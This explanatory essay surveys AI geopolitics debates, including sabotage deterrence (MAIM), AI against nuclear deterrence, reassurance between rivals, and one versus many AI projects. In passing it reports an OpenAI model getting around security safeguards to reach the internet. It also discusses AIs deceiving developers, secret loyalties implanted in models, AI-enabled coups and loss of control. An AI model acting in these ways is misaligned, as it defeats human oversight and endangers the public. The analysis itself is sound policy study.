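### Would states sabotage a project that was about to win?

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could keep any state from dominating. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics.

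If only one state had superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work), it could invent weapons much faster than anyone else. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise to leave them alone, so they would try to stop its AI project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none will dare to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

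The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which each side can answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, but MAIM works by prevention. A state can sabotage a rival's project without first having to survive an attack, and the threat can work even if nobody finds out who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The main difficulty is that the US, China and Russia could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

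Oscar Delaney, who reviewed the debate for IAPS, lists the forms sabotage might take. A state would probably start with cyberattacks and might then damage cables or grid connections. At the extreme, it could fire missiles at data centres or explode a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the target country.

#### Can rivals see what a project is doing?

Several critics doubt that a rival could know when to act. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They recommend inspecting data centres and verifying where chips are.

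The reply is right about races in general, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. Outsiders can count a company's chips without knowing whether the company is using them to serve customers or to improve its next model. Inspections would help only if the leader agreed to them, and a leader that wanted a monopoly would have the least reason to agree.

#### Where is the line?

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious line, because everybody can tell when a nuclear weapon has exploded. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no such line. A leader could add chips and automate its research gradually, so its rivals would never have one clear moment to act.

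Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the red line, but they think a vague line can also work. For example, the US has never said exactly which attacks would lead it to use nuclear weapons, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

Attacks on a power grid are easier to deter, since a state gains little from them in peacetime. Automating AI research is profitable every day, so companies will keep moving toward any vaguely defined limit. OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate on research tasks of a few hours between March and October 2026, but it is hard to say when during that rise a rival should have threatened missiles.

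A clear line could still come too late. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if those projections proved too optimistic.

#### Would the threat work, and would it start a war?

Rehman and colleagues also argue that a government gains nothing by giving in to threats of sabotage, because the worst sabotage would do is end the project, and giving in ends it too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still steer the government away from the most dangerous methods and make it move money from research to protection. This is a smaller benefit than preventing a monopoly.

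The objection also depends on the damage being limited to the project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that MAIM doesn't meet the established conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. A threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country may not be credible, and carrying it out could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate in small steps, so that each has time to understand the other and negotiate. They reject RAND's description of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", because they regard the attempt to dominate everyone as the real aggression.

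Delaney divides the question into three steps and estimates a probability for each, given the ones before it:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US gets superintelligence | 70% |
| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| The US backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three | 25% |

Some influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not act in time. China might also decide sabotage is unnecessary because it expects to copy American AI fast enough. These are reasons to doubt the first two steps. The 25% is one person's judgement, but it shows that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

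Even the shortest delay that Delaney counts would matter a lot. With the best Chinese models three to eight months behind, a six-month delay could erase most or all of the American lead, if China kept working in the meantime. (Delaney thinks China would probably agree to limit its own AI in return.)

MAIM also conflicts with the main argument for a national project. Aschenbrenner wants the government to lock out spies and protect the data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects so much that rivals see it as a serious escalation. Delaney explains that if good computer security makes cyberattacks impossible, a frightened rival has only more violent options left.

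### Do the reasons for racing also count against it?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions made by people who want the US to race to build superintelligence: that it would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who holds both should expect racing to fail.

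If superintelligence is decisive, a rival state has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but this contradicts the second assumption. The leader might keep its project secret, but the project is too large to hide. Or the rivals might believe they can win the race, but then the leader can't be sure of winning either.

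The leader would also have to control an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's army. Katzke and Futerman think the advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge might gain too much power over their own country.

These dangers change what states should want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it knew that the other would too. These invented payoffs to one state illustrate the difference:

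| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, the state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could raise its estimate above 50%. But if racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so inspections wouldn't help. The disagreement is therefore largely about how bad winning would be. Aschenbrenner expects a winning democracy to use its lead to stabilise the world, whereas Katzke and Futerman expect it to face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy.

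Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be largely separate from the rest of the economy. This might be true of a secret government laboratory. But the leading projects of 2026 are companies that use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to do research, so inspecting them would be much harder.

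The argument also works only against people who hold strong versions of both assumptions. Someone who wants the US to stay generally ahead of China in technology, but doesn't expect that lead to be decisive, can reject the first assumption. If a project would have to be many steps ahead to dominate, rivals would have less reason to attack it, though the leader would also have less to gain from racing.

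*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion with a formal model. It first considers a nuclear standoff, in which a state should strike first only if victory is worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage that retaliation would do, and π is the chance that the attack destroys all the enemy's weapons. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. To justify the attack, victory has to be worth at least 122 if π is 90%, and at least 9,100 if π is 10%. Striking first becomes less attractive as D increases.

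In the model's race for human-level AI, the loser can't retaliate because the winner dominates completely. A state that waits also does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because its rival keeps going. Each state therefore has a strong reason to move first, however large the shared danger is. Sabotage could restore a deterrent, because the loser would act before the winner finishes. Whether MAIM is realistic therefore affects how much states have to fear from a race.

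### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A lead in AI would be much less useful against a country that could still destroy the leader's cities. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the US can't force Russia to give up anything it considers vital, because Russia might respond by risking nuclear war. In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed whether AI could change this.

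An attacker would need to prevent retaliation. It could destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles after launch. Destroying the weapons would require finding them, and their owners have spent decades learning to hide them.

Submarines are the hardest to find. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly works through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could use decoys or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

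Missile launchers on trucks are easier for AI to find. The US probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. But the defender has cheap countermeasures here too, such as hanging nets over roads, building fake launchers and driving the real ones faster.

A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying everything. The table shows the chance that an attack destroys every weapon, assuming each target has the same chance of escaping, independently of the others.

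| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 submarines | All of 100 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The outcomes might not be independent, because a sensor that can detect one submarine might detect all of them. The attacker's chances would then be much better than in the table. But the attack would depend on the sensor working, and the attacker couldn't test a full surprise attack in advance. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI's claim to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon was, and act on that claim.

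Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues quote a suggestion that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see construction on this scale and have time to respond. They might not notice if the US became much better at analysing data it already collected, so such an advance could be more dangerous.

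Defenders might also be too slow. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that AI speeds up research on underwater sensors tenfold from 2030. By 2040, before the US had deployed the last of its twelve new missile submarines, the sensors would be a century more advanced. They would be fifty years ahead of what anyone had expected by the end of those submarines' working lives. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) likewise notes that changing strategic weapons usually takes a very long time, but suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race.

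Specialists disagree mainly because they have different expectations about how fast AI will find new ways to attack and how fast states will adapt. Deterrence will survive if nets, decoys and quieter submarines keep up, but Winter-Levy accepts that it could fail for a while if they don't. Specialists also disagree about how vulnerable launch networks are to cyberattack. IAPS notes that a state can cut these networks off from outside computers, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani think cyberattacks on them may be the most plausible way to stop retaliation. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior security officials and experts, and none was confident they could predict the outcome.

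The fear of losing deterrence could cause a war long before any state had lost it. An attacker has to be nearly certain its plan will work, but a defender might act on a suspicion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence might be undermined if a state merely believes its rival can find its hidden weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a state losing ground might let AI decide when to launch its missiles, much as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system automated part of that decision. Nuclear weapons may therefore stop an AI project from ruling the world, but the attempt would still be dangerous.

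### Could the leader reassure everyone else?

If fear could drive rivals to launch a preventive attack, the leader might reduce that risk by convincing them that it won't destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest, examines how the US could do this even if it were about to gain a decisive advantage. It cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the US sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning a war.

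The obvious way to reassure rivals is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Patell and Guest argue that rivals might not believe it, partly because AI could make breaking it less damaging to the US. A penalty of $1 trillion is about 3% of American output today, but it would be only 0.03% if AI made the economy a hundred times as large. Other countries would also find it hard to punish a US that no longer needed them, and American voters might not mind if their government broke a promise to an enemy.

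The other reason is that governments change. A president might make the promise sincerely, but a later one might not feel bound by it. Even the same leaders might become more aggressive once nobody could stop them. A government's good behaviour now is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage.

Measures that limit what the US can do would be more convincing than promises. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules their AI follows. Delaney suggests that the AI could refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to build a successor without this rule. Patell and Guest also consider hardware that prevents AI from gaining certain abilities, as well as limits on who in the government may use the most powerful systems. A rival would need a way to check that these limits were real, and the US might not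 want to accept such strict limits.

Patell and Guest conclude that complete reassurance would be very difficult if the rival were certain that the US would soon have a decisive advantage. But real governments will be less certain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the US will get it if it is, and a 50% chance that the US would then use it to destroy the rival. The rival would put its chance of being destroyed at 12.5%. If American restraint lowered the chance that the US would use its advantage this way to 25%, the danger would fall to about 6%. A government that would risk war at 10% but not at 6% would no longer attack. The reassurance also needs to last only until the rival expects to catch up.

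Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust each other not to use superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of building trust deliberately, and present restraint as one option to compare with others. Restraint could be combined with inspections, which would help rivals check how far a project had got and whether its limits were still in place.

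The US government would also have to reassure rivals about companies it doesn't fully control. The companies' accord with the White House is voluntary. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American power, even though the US government hadn't built it. So a rival might see a private American breakthrough as a national threat.

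## Would one dominant project be safer than many?

Attempting to dominate is dangerous because of what rivals fear, but a world with one dominant project might still be safer than a world with many powerful ones. That question is separate from which outcome is more likely. Someone can doubt that any project will dominate and still wish that one could, or expect one to dominate and want governments to prevent it.

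The two outcomes also call for different preparations. *Paths to singleton* points out that if a single AI makes all the decisions, its values have to be fully compatible with human survival, and getting them right might be the only problem that matters. If many AIs share power, building institutions that keep giving them reasons to cooperate with people may be more important.

### The case for one project

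Competition discourages caution because a company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. A project without close rivals could slow down by itself.

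A dominant project could also use methods that are safe but inefficient. In a comment on Hoffman's essay, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor imagined a small group far ahead of everyone else that invents nanotechnology, uses it to copy a human brain into a computer, and runs the copy very fast. A group with close rivals couldn't do this, because somebody would already have used nanotechnology for something more powerful. Hoffman agreed that a large advantage gives a project time for complicated plans, and thought safety would probably require such plans.

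Fewer projects might also mean fewer chances of a fatal mistake. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one would lose control is about 40%. Even if none did, many powerful actors would have AI that could help them design diseases or attack each other. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for taking a world of many AI powers more seriously, but accepts that such a world could be permanently unstable.

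However, a project without rivals is free to be careful but may have no reason to be. Its teams might compete with each other. If a government had created it to beat China, stopping just before it reached its goal could be politically impossible. The 40% figure is also too high if projects tend to succeed or fail together because they share methods. One huge project might train as many dangerous models as ten smaller ones.

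### Did Anthropic spend its lead on safety?

Anthropic narrowly led the Intelligence Index in November 2026, so its recent behaviour is a small test of whether a leader will use its lead this way. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as intended. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that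 more than 100 employees are also moving to safety work.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects a much smaller effect, with a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The delay stops one training run but not Anthropic's other research, so the January model can use whatever the company's researchers discover in the meantime.

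By this estimate, Anthropic has used about 3% of a three-month lead. But the estimate measures only how much later dangerous AI arrives. If the six weeks prevent someone from stealing the next model, they could be worth far more than three days.

It's also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's closest rival, OpenAI, had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

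Anthropic's new waiting period is better evidence that competition prevents longer delays. Amodei recommends that every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to develop the next one, but Anthropic will wait 14. BNN Bloomberg links the difference to pressure from investors in Anthropic, whose shares had been trading for less than two weeks. A project without rivals could presumably wait the full 90 days.

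Even that would gain only a few months. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those in Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which use the same group's model. Both sets of estimates assume that the waiting period applies throughout the takeoff.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
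|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's estimates) | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The larger disagreement is about how much time safety needs. As Gould and Bostock note, Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. By the earlier estimates, a project with ten times its rivals' chips would be 14 to 30 months ahead, which is enough time in Amodei's view but not in Lifland's. Lifland therefore wants an agreement with China to slow down. If rivals can agree to slow down, they can gain the time without one project dominating the others.

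### The case for many projects

With one dominant project, a single failure could be fatal. If its AI learned to deceive its developers, nobody else would have an AI good enough to notice or resist. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that one organisation also puts less effort into finding faults than many do together. Anthropic's security incidents support this, since the company found them only after OpenAI disclosed its own.

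Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that leading also makes other companies race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

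Having many projects also stops one group from deciding everything according to its own beliefs. According to Lotz, some Anthropic employees expect people to hand authority over to superintelligent systems safely instead of fighting to keep it, but Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. While several companies compete, people who dislike Anthropic's answer can use another company's AI. If Anthropic dominated all the other projects, its staff could settle the question among themselves for the whole world.

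Having many projects is also easier to reverse than having one dominant project. If competition goes badly, governments can still try to merge the projects, but it may be impossible to break up a project that already dominates.

All of this helps only with mistakes that people survive. Nine careful projects may not help if a tenth releases an engineered disease or an AI that quickly takes over. Having many projects also provides less protection if they all use the same training methods, because every AI could then have the same hidden fault.

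### How a few people could seize power

The developers themselves could be the danger. Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs help from thousands of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In a 2025 report for Forethought on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do these people's work and so remove the need for their consent.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone inside an AI company could train its models to be secretly loyal to one person, and those models might pass that loyalty on to the successors they help build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan the coup, hack their opponents' computers and design weapons.

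Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would make a power grab easier. Without competitors that could take its customers, the project would not have to sell its best AI and could keep it private. Fewer independent experts would be in a position to discover a secret loyalty in the AI. The project would also probably work more closely with the government, leaving fewer separate centres of power that could resist it.

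Bostrom's point that conspirators have to fear each other is less reassuring here, because one person with enough obedient AI systems doesn't need fellow conspirators.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and that several independent bodies have access to the best systems. These measures would be useful however many projects there were. Competition alone wouldn't stop a president from buying AI soldiers from five companies and ordering all five to make them obedient. Rival AIs would help only if they were good enough to uncover the plot and if courts, legislators or journalists could use them.

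### Should Western projects merge?

Western governments are best placed to choose between one project and many, because they could combine their countries' AI companies. Combining them would stop the companies from racing each other, but regulation might achieve much of the same effect.

It's harder to tell how a merger would affect the race with China. By pooling its chips, the US could get further ahead (perhaps by a year, going by Berg and Ho's estimate), which would let it slow down at the most dangerous point. But Forethought points out that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative. China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan.

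The effect on security is also uncertain. A merged project would have fewer separate systems to protect and more help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. If it grew larger than the separate companies would have been combined, it might also have more employees and buildings to protect.

Power would almost certainly become more concentrated under one dominant project. A government could limit this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians. But a government can cancel rules it made for its own project, whereas a company in a competitive market has to serve its customers to survive. Forethought asks what would make the project obey such rules once it became extremely powerful.

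Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power. That seems reasonable for a merger whose main benefit is a year's lead. The case for merging would be stronger if a year were enough to make AI safe, or if the separate companies had proved unable to protect their models.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of the future even if many projects remain and none attacks anyone. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces those contributions, economies and governments depend on people less, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

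Suppose two equally large companies both use AI. One lets it make all the decisions and grows 10% a year. The other has people review important decisions and grows 5%. After 50 years, the second company has only about 9% of their combined business. Its managers could instead keep up by gradually dropping these reviews, and each step would look sensible to them. Countries face similar pressure when an AI can command an army or run a ministry faster than people can.

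One objection is that people make the rules, so they can tax AI companies, own shares in them, and require human approval for important decisions. But a country that does this alone may grow more slowly than its rivals, so governments might need to agree on common rules. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests giving people personal AI assistants that find partners and negotiate agreements for them, which would make large-scale cooperation much easier. This would work only if ordinary people's assistants were about as capable as the AIs that companies and governments used.

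A dominant project could end competitive pressure by imposing the same rules on everyone. However, it wouldn't need people's work or taxes either, so they would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled it. With many projects, people could lose their bargaining power slowly, which would at least give them time to notice and respond while they still had some influence.

### Would a method for controlling many AIs also control one?

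Taylor doubted that the number of projects makes much difference to which safety methods work. She argued that if a method makes many superintelligent AIs cooperate with people, one group could run all of those AIs as a single system and use the same method. She also argued that if people know how to make one AI act faithfully for a person, they can give every person or group such an AI, and the AIs can then cooperate on their owners' behalf.

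Hoffman thought this was plausible but far from certain, and compared AI projects to corporations, which do more harm when they have a monopoly or collude. Hoffman imagined a few big firms that rent out many weaker AI assistants. In this scenario, any firm could become more efficient by putting all its resources into one powerful AI, but the other firms' assistants would notice and stop it.

A single owner could copy part of this arrangement by running several AIs that watch each other. That might catch an AI that disobeyed the owner, but it wouldn't restrain the owner, who could switch off the AIs that objected. In Hoffman's example, by contrast, the watchers belong to rival firms that would lose if one of them cheated. Taylor's argument therefore applies better to the danger that people can't control AI than to the danger that the wrong people control it.

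### How far do the estimates depend on guesses?

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try to make one nation dominant, and a one-third chance that it will aim for a world in which several nations share power. It gives an attempt at dominance a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It gives an attempt to share power a three-in-four chance, because that would involve fewer shortcuts on safety and less potential for misuse.

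Multiplying these guesses gives about a 17% chance of one dominant nation (2/3 × 1/4), 25% for several powers (1/3 × 3/4) and 58% for catastrophe. Attempts at dominance account for 50 of those 58 percentage points. The first row of the table shows this estimate, and the other rows change one or two of the guesses.

| Chance that the leader tries for dominance | Chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe | Chance that sharing power avoids catastrophe | One dominant nation | Several powers | Catastrophe |
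|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 25% | 75% | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| 33% | 25% | 75% | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| 67% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| 67% | 25% | 25% | 17% | 8% | 75% |

The multiplication can't show which outcome is safer, because choosing the numbers in the second and third columns already assumes an answer. Someone who trusts a careful leader more than a group of rivals could swap those two numbers, as in the third row, and conclude that dominance is three times as safe.

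The 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe also applies to an unusually cooperative world. In most of the essay's examples of shared power, governments reach a treaty or build superintelligence together. In one, they put all frontier AI development in a single data centre complex that they inspect jointly, which amounts to one project with several owners. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their Chinese rivals keep racing instead, the chance could be much lower than 75%. The last row shows the result if it is only 25%.
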